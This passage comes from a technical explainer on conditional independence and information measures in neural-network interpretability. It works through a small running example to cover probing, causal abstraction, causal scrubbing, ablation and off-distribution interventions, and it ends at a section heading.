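I(Y; H | T) = Ent(Y | T) − Ent(Y | H, T) = Ent(Y | T).

The second term is zero because H determines Y. Once T is known, the information that H still provides about Y therefore equals the remaining uncertainty about Y, so T screens off H from Y only if T determines Y on every input that occurs.

Conditional independence is easier to satisfy in models with noise. In the earlier student example, focus and study time screen off sleep from the test score, even though noise still makes the score vary. In a deterministic network, all the variation left in Y after conditioning on the feature comes from H.

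In the running example, let H be the pair (A, B), and let T be 1 if A or B is on and 0 otherwise. If T = 0, S must be 0. If T = 1, which has probability 3/8, the input is 011, 110 or 111, so S is 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. S then has 0.918 bits of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty given T is 3/8 × 0.918 = 0.344 bits. Without T, the uncertainty about S is 1.299 bits, so knowing T removes about 73% of it. If the output is instead whether S is at least 1, T determines it, leaving 0 bits.

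The result is 0 bits because "A or B is on" and "S is at least 1" are true for the same inputs. We can always get 0 bits by choosing T = Y, because once we know the output, earlier layers add no information about it. A result of 0 bits shows that T predicts the output, but the network may never compute T on the way to the output.

A coarse feature can usually determine only a coarse output. For example, whether the subject is singular or plural might determine which of "is" and "are" a language model gives a higher probability, but it can't determine the model's probability for every possible next word.

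The remaining information also depends on which inputs occur. If 111 never occurs, T fixes S, and the remaining information drops from 0.344 bits to 0. A comment on the forum post *small foundational puzzle for causal theories* makes a similar point about causal explanations of networks. If a high-level account is valid on one set of inputs, we can construct another network that behaves identically on those inputs but violates the account once we add a new input.

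The identity applies to a whole layer. Conditioning on a feature can make the output independent of another part of the layer without determining the output. Suppose a fourth independent bit, X4, passes through the layer unchanged and the output is A + X4. The output and B are dependent because A and B both use X2. Given A, the output is independent of B, although it still varies with X4.

### Discarded detail acts as shared noise

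If T doesn't determine Y, someone who knows only T has to describe Y with probabilities. The detail that T leaves out often affects several variables, so it can't always be treated as a noise term in a structural causal model, which usually affects only one.

Suppose an analyst leaves X2 out of the running example and describes it using only X1, X3, A, B and S. A is 0 when X1 = 0 and equals X2 when X1 = 1, so in the second case A looks like a coin toss to the analyst. B depends on X3 in the same way. The analyst might therefore draw the arrows X1 → A and X3 → B, and give A and B each their own coin toss.

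This graph implies that A and B are independent given X1 and X3. In the actual network, A and B are always equal when X1 and X3 are both 1, because both then equal X2. In that case, which has probability 1/4, they share one full bit, so I(A; B | X1, X3) = 0.25. The graph also gives the wrong probabilities for the output:

| S | Actual probability | Probability with private noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/8 | 9/16 |
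| 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Private noise halves the chance that both units are on. The average of S is 1/2 in both columns, so an analyst who checks only the average won't notice the mistake.

We can correct the graph by putting X2 back or adding an unnamed common cause of A and B. Private noise would be correct if A and B each used a separate omitted bit and the two bits were independent. Features in the same layer of a trained network usually depend on many of the same earlier activations, so we should expect them to share some of the omitted details.

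An early attempt to replace a network with a graph of features used private noise. In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) turned image classifiers into Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph in which each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. One of the classifiers recognized handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. For each layer, they extracted a few features, such as weighted sums of the activations, and divided each feature's range into intervals. They then estimated the tables by counting how often inputs from a dataset fell into each combination of intervals.

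In one example, an output feature is 0 with probability 0.05 when two features of the previous layer are 1 and 0. The classifier has no random step, so this uncertainty must come from other differences between inputs that share those two feature values.

Each feature's parents are all the features of the previous layer, and no arrows connect features in the same layer. The graph therefore implies that features in the same layer are independent given those of the previous layer. Berthier and colleagues assumed this structure and used the data only to fill in the tables.

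In the running example, with X1 and X3 as the first features and A and B as the next, their method gives probability 1/16 to the combination X1 = X3 = 1, A = 1 and B = 0, which no input produces. This matters for one of the uses they propose, a monitor that flags an input as an outlier if the Bayesian network gives it probability zero. They prove that every input from the original dataset has a positive probability, so the monitor never flags one. But if the graph treats shared noise as private, the network can also give positive probabilities to combinations that never occurred in the data, and the monitor will then miss some unusual inputs.

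### What a limited observer can use

A coarse feature restricts what an observer knows. We can also restrict what the observer is able to work out.

Researchers often train probes to find out whether a layer contains a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected that a representation can't hold more information about such a property than the sentence it came from. If the representation identifies the sentence, it holds exactly as much. Every layer that identifies the sentence therefore has the same mutual information with a given property, even in an untrained network. This means mutual information can't show what training has achieved.

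The ideal observer behind mutual information can decode anything that is decodable in principle. Xu and colleagues proposed usable information in 2020, which replaces this observer with one who has to pick a predictor from a fixed family V, such as all logistic regressions. Let Ent_V(Y | R) be the lowest average loss, in bits, that predictors in the family can approach when they see R, and let Ent_V(Y) be the same quantity when they see nothing. The usable information that R holds about Y is

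Ent_V(Y) − Ent_V(Y | R).

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality no longer applies, so a layer can make information more usable than it was in the input.

Hewitt and colleagues extended the idea to conditional claims in 2021 and called the method conditional probing. They measure how much R adds for an observer who already has a baseline C:

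Ent_V(Y | C) − Ent_V(Y | C, R).

In practice, an analyst trains one probe on C and another on both C and R, then subtracts the second probe's loss from the first's. For example, C could represent a word on its own, and R could represent the same word after the network has processed its context.

The unit D = X1 XOR X2 from the previous section shows how far usable and ordinary information can differ. Suppose the bits are fair and the observer can use only logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and turns that sum into a probability. No weighted sum of X1 and X2 helps predict D, so the best available prediction is always 1/2. But D equals X1 + X2 − 2A, so an observer who also sees A can predict D almost perfectly.

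| Observer already has | We add | Ordinary information about D | Usable information about D |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | A | 0 | 1 |
| X2 | X1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | A | 0.311 | 0.311 |

In the first row, the condition fixes both A and D, so they are automatically independent. But A still gives the limited observer a full bit of usable information about D, because the network has already done a step that logistic regression can't do. Independence given the input is therefore trivial in the standard sense, but not when it is defined by usable information.

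In the second row, X1 and X2 together determine D, yet X1 adds no usable information, so a conditional probe can find nothing even where the dependence is as strong as possible. The third row shows why it helps to condition on the baseline. If we probed A and the two bits separately, we would credit A with an advantage of 0.311 bits over the baseline and miss most of what it adds.

All of these numbers depend on the family V, and it isn't clear which one to choose. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself, while a weak one may miss information that later layers can read easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) lists several attempts to solve this problem: controlling for a probe's capacity to memorize, measuring the trade-off between its accuracy and complexity, scoring probes by description length, and training probes without labels.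 The paper describes the debate as never settled. Even with a well-chosen family, a probe may find information that the network never uses.

### If any feature is allowed

Analysts face a similar choice when they test causal explanations. Analysts using Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction propose a simple algorithm, swap the value of one of its variables between two inputs, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The variable may not correspond to a single unit, so they first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which represent the variable.

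Sutter and colleagues proved that if alignment maps can be any invertible function, then any algorithm matches any network under these swaps, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit and leave at least one spare unit per layer.
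- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

The argument relies mostly on the second assumption. If a layer's activations identify the input, the alignment map can set one coordinate to the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input, even if the network itself never computes the variable. The other coordinates encode the input. After a swap, the coordinates show which input the network received and which value the analyst inserted. The inverse map can then send them to activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

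For example, the unit z with weights 1, 1.001 and 1.003 has a different value for each input, so a sufficiently flexible map could compute D, or any other function of the three bits, from z.

Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but note that some can fail. For example, a language model's last layer may in theory be unable to rank certain words first, although this seems to be rare in practice. They also point out that their theorem only proves that a suitable map exists. It doesn't imply that an analyst could learn the map from limited data.

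They therefore trained maps on two tasks. In the first, a small network receives four objects and computes whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. Which layers appeared to represent the two equalities depended on the choice of map. With only linear maps, an algorithm that computes the equalities separately matched the network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

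In the second task, the model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and it has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but nonlinear maps also matched the algorithm to them after training, though less accurately. The theorem assumes that the network gives correct answers, so it doesn't cover these cases. They suggest that a flexible map can supply a computation that the network lacks.

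The maps also had limits. In the first task, an algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. The researchers attribute this to insufficient capacity in the nonlinear maps. In the second task, accuracy was low when test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that far too many systems count as running a given computation if we may match physical states to computational states however we like. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm in this minimal sense, because the maps do give control over its output. But they deny that every implementation explains what the network does, because a good explanation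 should also predict behaviour on new inputs. For instance, if a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces uses a general procedure for sameness, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too.

The failure on new names shows that some alignment maps don't meet this standard. We can apply the same standard to screening off by choosing T on some inputs and measuring Ent(Y | T) on others. This would expose a feature that memorizes the right answers, but it would not exclude T = Y, for which Ent(Y | T) is 0 bits on all inputs.

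Other researchers want to restrict the candidate explanations in advance. The slides for *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* propose drawing these explanations from linguistic theory, such as rules for how words agree. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

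### Linear maps can also mislead

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, which can't look up arbitrary answers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such maps can still find features the network doesn't use. A linear map can join a direction that separates the inputs by some property with an unrelated direction in the same layer that steers the output.

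For example, suppose that a language model writes a plural verb if an activation n is positive, and that n = −1 for sentences with a singular subject. A second activation g is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if the subject is a woman, but no later unit takes g as input, so, like the duplicate unit C, it doesn't affect the output. We can rewrite the two activations as u = g and v = n − g, so that n = u + v. A sentence about a man has u = −1 and v = 0. If we replace u with its value from a sentence about a woman, we get n = 1, and the model writes a plural verb. Our choice of coordinates alone makes the model appear to use gender to choose the verb's number.

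The paper reports the same effect in trained models. In Pythia-1B, the researchers found a feature through which the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had weaker effects, but adding a linear map on just two coordinates was enough. The paper also proves that rotations can create such features under stricter conditions.

This feature is unlikely to mislead anyone, because English verbs clearly don't agree with gender, but another of the paper's examples is more plausible. When people add two-digit numbers, they carry a one if the last digits sum to 10 or more, and researchers had suggested that language models might do the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of map produced a feature that behaved like this carry. Replacing its value in the problem 27 + 64 with the value from a problem without a carry should change the answer from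 91 to 81, and such swaps often succeeded.

To check whether the model needed this feature, Sutter and colleagues removed the two directions the map had found. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The small drop is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on the feature, but not proof, because other parts of a network can compensate for a removed feature. The geometry of the learned directions was also suspicious. The direction that separated problems with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas for genuine subject-verb agreement the two could line up.

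## Resampling activations from other inputs

Sutter and colleagues removed a carry feature from Llama-3.1-8B to find out whether the model needs it. Analysts can also resample an activation, which means keeping every part of the network and replacing the activation with its value on a different input, the donor. If a feature screens off an activation from the output, any donor with the same feature value should have the same effect on the output. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a test for whole explanations, called causal scrubbing.

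### Forcing two units to be independent

To test whether A and B are independent in the running example, we can compute A on one random input and B on another, and let the network add the two values. This makes A and B independent whatever the weights are. If they were already independent, resampling won't change the distribution of S.

Each unit is on for a quarter of inputs, so with separate donors both are on (S = 2) with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. In the original network, that probability is 1/8.

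Now suppose the claim is only that A and B are independent given X2. We draw a reference input, then choose separate donors for A and B from the inputs with the same value of X2. If X2 = 1, each unit is on for half of the possible donors, so both are on with probability 1/4. Since X2 = 1 half the time, S = 2 again has probability 1/8. The probabilities of S = 0 and S = 1 also return to their original values.

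The average of S is 1/2 in all these cases, because S is a sum and each unit is still on a quarter of the time. An analyst who checks only the average output would therefore accept the false claim that A and B are independent.

Drawing separate donors has the same effect as the shuffling in the permutation test described earlier. The permutation test measures the association between A and B, whereas resampling feeds the shuffled values to the rest of the network and measures the output. Resampling can miss a dependence that hardly affects the output, or that doesn't affect the statistic the analyst has chosen.

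Conditional mutual information measures how much the swap changes the joint distribution of the units themselves. If the donors agree on C, the values a, b and c occur together after the swap with probability P(c) P(a | c) P(b | c). I(A; B | C) is the average of log [P(a, b, c) / (P(c) P(a | c) P(b | c))] over the original distribution.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

Most explanations involve more than two units. In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis has three parts:

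- G, the network's own graph, usually including the calculation of the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is).
- I, a graph of features that people can understand.
- A correspondence that assigns each feature in I to a different node in G. An arrow between two features requires an arrow between their nodes.

Under the hypothesis, nodes of G without a feature are unimportant. Analysts only need to know which inputs have the same feature value and don't have to specify how an activation encodes that feature.

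In an example from Chan and colleagues, a network receives three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Its units P, Q and R feed into a unit V. The hypothesis is that P computes whether the first number is greater than 3, Q computes whether the second is, V computes whether at least one of them is, and R and the third number don't matter. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so under this hypothesis, P's value on one input can replace its value on the other.

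One run of causal scrubbing works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. The label keeps its reference value.
2. Choose a donor for V at random among the inputs that agree with the reference on whether at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3.
3. Don't copy V's value from this donor. Instead, choose new donors for the units that feed into V. P's donor must agree with V's donor on whether the first number is greater than 3, and Q's donor must agree with it on the second. R's donor can be any input.
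4. For P, keep the first number of its donor and take the other two numbers from a random input. Do the same for Q with the second number.
5. Compute P, Q and R from these inputs, then V, and finally the loss.

Repeating this for many reference inputs gives the scrubbed loss. A single run can mix values from many inputs. Chan and colleagues represent this by redrawing the network as a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path from input to output.

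They measure success as

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss),

where the shuffled loss is what we get after randomly reassigning the network's outputs to the labels. A score of 100% means that the scrubbed network does as well as the original, and 0% means that it does no better than shuffled outputs. Scores can also be negative or above 100%.

In *Causal Scrubbing*, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research applied the method to a transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced and to a small language model with induction heads. Induction heads are attention heads that help the model predict B after A if AB has already appeared in the text. The researchers report that the main claims about the parenthesis checker held up, but some detailed claims about how it represents information did not. They also found that the scores sometimes didn't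 match their own sense of how well they understood the model.

A score such as 80% is hard to interpret without a reference point. Two of Shi and colleagues' tests provide one by comparing a proposed circuit with random circuits. The user can choose what share of random circuits the proposed one must beat in faithfulness, and the test gives a p-value for that comparison.

### What the procedure preserves

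The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves two results about the inputs that end up in the tree.

For every node of the hypothesis graph, the features that feed into it keep the joint distribution they have on real inputs. In the example, "the first number is greater than 3" and "the second number is greater than 3" are true together as often as in the dataset. This is because V's donor fixes both of these features, and the donor is itself a random draw from the dataset. If we draw a random input and then pick at random among the inputs with the same feature value, the result has the same distribution as the first draw.

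This result applies to the features in the hypothesis, not to the activations. If an analyst assigns constant features to A and B, it is trivially true of those features, but the probability that both units are on still falls from 1/8 to 1/16.

The other result is that, among all distributions with this property, causal scrubbing uses the one with maximum entropy. It preserves the relationships that the hypothesis requires and makes everything else as random as possible. In the running example, without any restriction, all 64 possible pairs of donors for A and B are equally likely, which gives 6 bits of entropy. If the donors must agree on X2, 32 pairs remain, for 5 bits. If both donors must match the reference input exactly, only 8 pairs remain, for 3 bits.

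The proof relies on conditional mutual information. Let y be the value of a feature, x the values that feed into it, and z the values in the rest of the tree at that stage. Writing Ent for entropy as before, and using the fact that x determines y, we have

Ent(x, z) = Ent(x) + Ent(y, z) − Ent(y) − I(x; z | y).

The first result fixes Ent(x) and Ent(y), and the same argument applied one step closer to the output shows that Ent(y, z) is already as large as possible. The total is therefore largest when I(x; z | y) = 0. Causal scrubbing achieves this because it chooses a donor using only the value of y.

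Each branch of the scrubbed tree is independent of the rest given the feature that connects them. The procedure imposes these independences rather than discovering them, then checks whether the behaviour persists, so a good score is only as informative as the chosen measure of behaviour.

### Shared and separate donors

Two units can also share a donor, which keeps their values consistent with each other. To compare the options, suppose the correct answer for each input is the value of S in the original network, and the loss is the squared error. The original loss is then 0 and the shuffled loss is 1.

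| Donors for A and B | Chance that S = 2 | Average of S | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random input for both | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0% |
| Separate random inputs | 1/16 | 1/2 | 12.5% |
| One input that agrees on X2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Separate inputs that agree on X2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 50% |

With random donors, imposing the false independence raises the score from 0% to 12.5%. Breaking the link between A and B reduces the variance of S from 1/2 to 3/8, so the scrubbed network makes fewer large errors. The appendix describes the same effect when an analyst splits an error term in two and takes the halves from separate donors. The halves partly average out, so the explanation looks better than it should.

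A and B are independent given X2, but the last row scores only 50% because its hypothesis also implies, falsely, that X2 screens off both units from S. To test only the independence, an analyst can compare the rows for shared and separate donors. If A and B are independent given the feature, the two rows must match, as they do for X2.

By default, causal scrubbing uses one random donor for all the unimportant units that feed into the same node, and different donors for different nodes. If neither A nor B had a feature in the hypothesis, they would share a donor, so the procedure would not test their independence. The analyst could test it by giving each unit its own constant feature.

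The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* considers shared and separate donors equally reasonable, but notes that they test different hypotheses. It gives two reasons for not using a separate donor for every unimportant node. First, the result would depend on how we draw the graph, since we could treat a layer of attention heads as one node or as many. Second, the inputs to the scrubbed network should keep some of their usual correlations, even if we don't know which ones matter.

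### Why not set an activation to zero

Researchers more often test whether a unit matters by ablation, replacing its activation with zero or with its average over the dataset. Chan and colleagues prefer resampling because by "this unit doesn't matter" they mean that the unit carries no relevant information about the current input. The output can still depend on the unit's value, since an enormous value would probably ruin it. Resampling tests for relevant information by substituting the unit's activation from another input, which keeps the value in its usual range but makes it unrelated to the current input.

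The appendix gives three objections to zero and mean ablation:

- They can create values that the network never produces. In the running example, the average of A is 1/4, but A is always 0 or 1.
- They can shift the output in an arbitrary direction. Suppose that fixing an irrelevant unit at its average happens to raise a model's predictions. If the predictions were already too high, the unit appears useful, and if they were too low, it appears harmful.
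- They remove variation that the network relies on. Suppose that researchers trained a model with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, and that the model learned to use a backup unit whenever a certain unit is 0. Zero ablation then makes the main unit look useless, because the backup takes over. Resampling it would damage the output.

These are good reasons to prefer resampling when testing whether a unit carries information. However, resampling can create combinations of values that the network never produces, even if each value is normal on its own.

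### Wrong hypotheses that pass

Other researchers tested causal scrubbing on small artificial graphs for which they knew the correct explanation. One graph added four digits from left to right, and each of the 24 hypotheses specified a different order of addition. The correct order gave a loss of 0, as did swapping the first two digits, because this doesn't change any intermediate sum. For the other orders, the loss increased with the number of intermediate sums they got wrong. For comparison, shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2.

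The method can't distinguish two descriptions of the same function, though. For positive numbers, "the first is greater than the second" is equivalent to "the reciprocal of the first is less than the reciprocal of the second". A graph that computed the reciprocals passed with a loss of 0 under a hypothesis that only compared the numbers. The hypothesis was correct about the result of this part of the graph but left out how the graph computed it. To test how a graph computes a result, the analyst has to give the intermediate steps their own nodes. A hypothesis that lists the steps of quicksort, for example, should fail on a network that uses mergesort.

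More seriously, errors can cancel, so a hypothesis that predicts the wrong outputs can still pass. In one test, the network received two random bits and always returned the first, although the correct answer was their XOR. Its average absolute error was 0.5. Testing the false hypothesis that it returned the second bit also gave an error of 0.5, because resampling the first bit fixed as many answers as it broke.

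In another test, the network added three digits and a fourth number, either −1 or 1, and then mistakenly added 2. The hypothesis was that the fourth number had no effect. Resampling it left the error at 2 half the time, reduced it to 0 a quarter of the time and raised it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error stayed at 2, so the hypothesis recovered all of the loss. With squared errors, the average would have risen from 4 to 6 and shown that the hypothesis was wrong.

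A false hypothesis can even improve performance. The appendix gives the example of a model that has to guess the last bit of a scrambled code, which it cannot work out. On easy inputs, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard inputs, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can also say that it doesn't know, for 0 points. Its best strategy is to guess on easy inputs and say that it doesn't know on hard ones, which earns 0.25 points on average.

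Now suppose that the hypothesis correctly describes the guesses on easy inputs but includes the false claim that the model has the correct answer on hard ones. Half the donors for a hard input are then easy inputs on which the model happened to guess the hard input's correct answer. The scrubbed model therefore scores 10 points on half of the hard inputs, and its overall average rises to about 2.6. An analyst who checks only for drops in performance would accept this hypothesis.

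Comparing the loss on each input rather than the average would catch the cancellation in both tests. One commenter on the appendix proposed comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original ones, noting that sin(x) and cos(x) are equally far from zero on average, so an analyst who measured only that distance could mistake one for the other. The reply was that explanations would then have to account for random noise in the network, which often isn't interesting. Matching outputs also wouldn't prove that an explanation is complete, because a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) has the same output as its first term alone.

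The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original hypothesis and the addition allow it. If any addition changes the predicted loss considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the running example, separate random donors give a squared error of 7/8. If the adversary requires A and B to share a donor, the error rises to 1, which shows that A and B are dependent.

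The adversary can't help if we measure only the average of S. Each unit is on a quarter of the time however we constrain the two units' donors, so the average remains 1/2. A harsher version would use the worst swap the hypothesis allows instead of a random one. If donors need to agree only on X2, this version could turn on both units whenever X2 = 1 and raise the average to 1. It would then reject a hypothesis whose independence claim is true.

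It is also unclear how to combine hypotheses that divide the network into incompatible parts. According to the appendix, probably no efficient method could reject every false explanation.

### Features that no other input shares

A hypothesis also passes if no other input can supply replacement activations. Suppose an analyst chooses the unit z, with weights 1, 1.001 and 1.003, as the feature for both A and B. Each input has its own value of z, so the only possible donor is the reference input. A and B therefore never change, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This corresponds to conditioning on the whole input.

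Even a coarser feature may rarely repeat in a small dataset. If a feature has 1,000 equally likely values and the dataset contains 100 prompts, about 91% of prompts will have no donor other than themselves. A high score is then weak evidence about the feature. Analysts can reveal this problem by reporting how many donors were available or how often the swaps changed an activation. One idea in the appendix is to limit how much a hypothesis may reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs. In the running example, conditioning on X2 reduces the entropy from 6 bits to 5, while conditioning on z reduces it to 3, which leaves only the variation in the reference input.

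For a continuous feature, requiring exact agreement would usually rule out every other donor. The appendix therefore suggests writing an activation as an estimate plus a residual and resampling only the residual. For instance, if an activation is roughly twice the length of a sentence, the analyst keeps twice the length as the estimate and takes the residual from another sentence. The sum may be a value that no real sentence produces.

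### Combinations that the network never produces

The duplicated unit C = ReLU(A) shows why unusual combinations can be both useful and misleading. If we resample A from random donors but leave C unchanged, C no longer equals ReLU(A) in 3/8 of runs, a mismatch that never occurs in the real network. S changes in exactly those runs. If we instead resample only C, S never changes. The swaps correctly show that the output uses A and not C.

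We now add a unit W = ReLU(A − C) and change the output to A + B + 10W. W is 0 on every real input, so the output on those inputs is unchanged. But if we resample C, then A = 1 and C = 0 in 3/16 of runs, and in those runs W adds 10 to the output. This raises the average output from 0.5 to about 2.4. The increase comes entirely from W, but an analyst might take it as evidence that C has a large role in normal behaviour.

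We can avoid this by choosing donors for C that agree on A, but then C never changes, so the test passes automatically and can't show which of the two units the output uses. Donors that separate the units put the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that exhaustively swapping coordinates between real activations produces points outside the set of real activations, unless that set is a box aligned with the coordinates. For example, if the real activations form a disc of radius r centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at a distance of √2 r from the centre. The box requirement is essentially the rectangle condition behind variation independence. In the running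 example, A and B satisfy this condition, so taking their values from separate donors changes how often each combination occurs but never creates a new one. A and C don't satisfy it, so separate donors can create new combinations.

They also found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two groups of inputs, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping coordinates of a learned alignment map. Such a shift is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can be "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs.

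In one of the paper's examples, four activations, h1 to h4, feed into three ReLU units, and the network outputs class A if the sum of the units is positive. The third unit, ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), is 0 for every real input. An analyst takes the class-B activations (0, 0, 1, 0) and adds the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to get (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs class A, as the analyst expected, but only because the third unit has become active.

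In real networks, it is hard to tell whether an intervention has succeeded in this way. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on all the test prompts, so they didn't affect the models' normal decisions. After each intervention, they turned the pathways off. If a successful intervention then stopped working, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

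Distance from natural activations did not reliably identify interventions that used the planted pathways. On a task with gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Interventions that used the planted pathways tended to stay closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. This is a problem for tools such as *reward-lens* (2026), a library that flags activations by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a value is from the average relative to the usual variation. In Liu and Chen's tests, this measure scored between 0.28 and 0.82. The library's default threshold of 2 also seems low for activations with many dimensions. With ten dimensions and normally distributed activations, it would flag about 95% of natural ones.

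Liu and Chen's own test restricts units later in the network to the ranges they have in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their usual ranges. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the scores on the three larger models fell to 0.39 to 0.70. Restricting later activity to natural combinations helped on some tasks but not on others.

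They also applied this test to the four models without planted pathways. When they replaced all the activations at one layer and position with those from a donor, none of the apparent successes depended on units outside their usual ranges. With most other methods, almost none did. The main exception was an alignment search in Qwen2.5-7B that was not allowed to use the directions that carried the information. About 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement depended on out-of-range units.

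This is reassuring about simple resampling, but it doesn't rule out hidden pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the wrong successes that came from unusual combinations of normal values. The state A = 1 and C = 0 is such a combination. Liu and Chen's swaps also used one donor at one place in the network, whereas causal scrubbing can combine many donors in a single run.

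## Adding noise to every unit

Resampling varies an activation by taking its value from another input. Analysts can also keep the input fixed and add a random number to every unit. This makes independence claims meaningful even for a single input, but the conclusion can depend on the amount of noise.

### Private noise and the Markov condition

In the standard construction, each unit computes its usual function of its parents' values and then adds a random term of its own. This term usually comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. We can call its standard deviation the size of the noise. The running example becomes

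A = ReLU(X1 + X2 − 1) + N1
B = ReLU(X2 + X3 − 1) + N2
S = A + B + N3

where N1, N2 and N3 are independent of each other and of the input. S uses the noisy values of A and B, so the noise travels through the network.

When each unit has its own independent noise, the network is a structural causal model in which the Markov condition holds for A, B and S, even if the input is fixed.

For the input 110, the original network always gives A = 1, B = 0 and S = 1. With noise of equal size on all three units, we get:

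| Quantities | Condition | Shared bits without noise | Shared bits with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and S | Input | 0 | 0.29 |
| A and B | Input | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | Input and S | 0 | 0.21 |

In the first row, the noise in A accounts for a third of the variance of S, so the two share ½ log₂(3/2) = 0.29 bits. The zero in the second row is now informative, because an arrow from A to B could have made the value nonzero. In the third row, S is a collider. d-separation gives the right answer in all three rows because every unit now has its own noise term, which the rule requires.

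Noise also removes an obstacle to faithfulness. With Gaussian noise on every unit, any combination of A, B and S can occur, so the intersection axiom holds. Faithfulness can still fail if two effects cancel.

However, these claims are now about a noisy network that nobody trained. Making the noise very small doesn't recover the original network's result. As long as the noise on A, B and S is the same size, A and S share 0.29 bits however small the noise is, and this drops to 0 only when the noise is removed. If the noise on S is ten times larger than the noise on A and B, A and S share only 0.007 bits.

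Noise can also change the network's average output. The unit W = ReLU(A − C) from the previous section is 0 on every real input, because C is an exact copy of A. If we add noise of size 0.1 to C alone, W averages 0.04, and an output that includes 10W rises by 0.4 on average.

### When the noise decides the answer

A copied unit shows how much can depend on the noise. Let A follow a standard normal distribution across inputs, and let C be a copy of A with noise of size s. The output Y reads A directly, not C, and has noise of size t:

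C = A + noise of size s
Y = A + noise of size t

Given C, the variance that remains in A is s²/(1 + s²). The variance of Y given C is this amount plus t², and its variance given both A and C is t². For normal variables, the shared information is half the logarithm of the ratio of these two variances:

I(A; Y | C) = ½ log₂ [ 1 + s² / ((1 + s²) t²) ]

With t = 0.01, we get:

| Noise on the copy (s) | Bits that A and Y share given C |
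|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 |

In the first row, C determines A, so A and Y are independent given C, as with the duplicated unit earlier. For the same network, an analyst who chooses s = 0.001 would find that A and Y are almost independent given C, while one who chooses s = 0.1 would find that they are strongly dependent given C.

When both noise sizes are small, the answer depends only on their ratio, so it has no single limit as the noise shrinks. If s = t, the answer is about half a bit at any small size. It approaches 0 if s shrinks much faster than t, and grows without limit if t shrinks much faster than s.

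Adding noise lets an analyst tell that Y is computed from A and not from the copy, which no recording of the original network could show. For all positive s and t, C and Y are independent given A, but A and Y are dependent given C. Less noise makes this dependence harder to detect. With t = 0.01, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 390 inputs for a 50% chance of detecting it when s = 0.001, and about 38,000 when s = 0.0001. But the number of bits depends as much on the analyst's choice of noise as on the network.

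### The claim that networks compress their inputs

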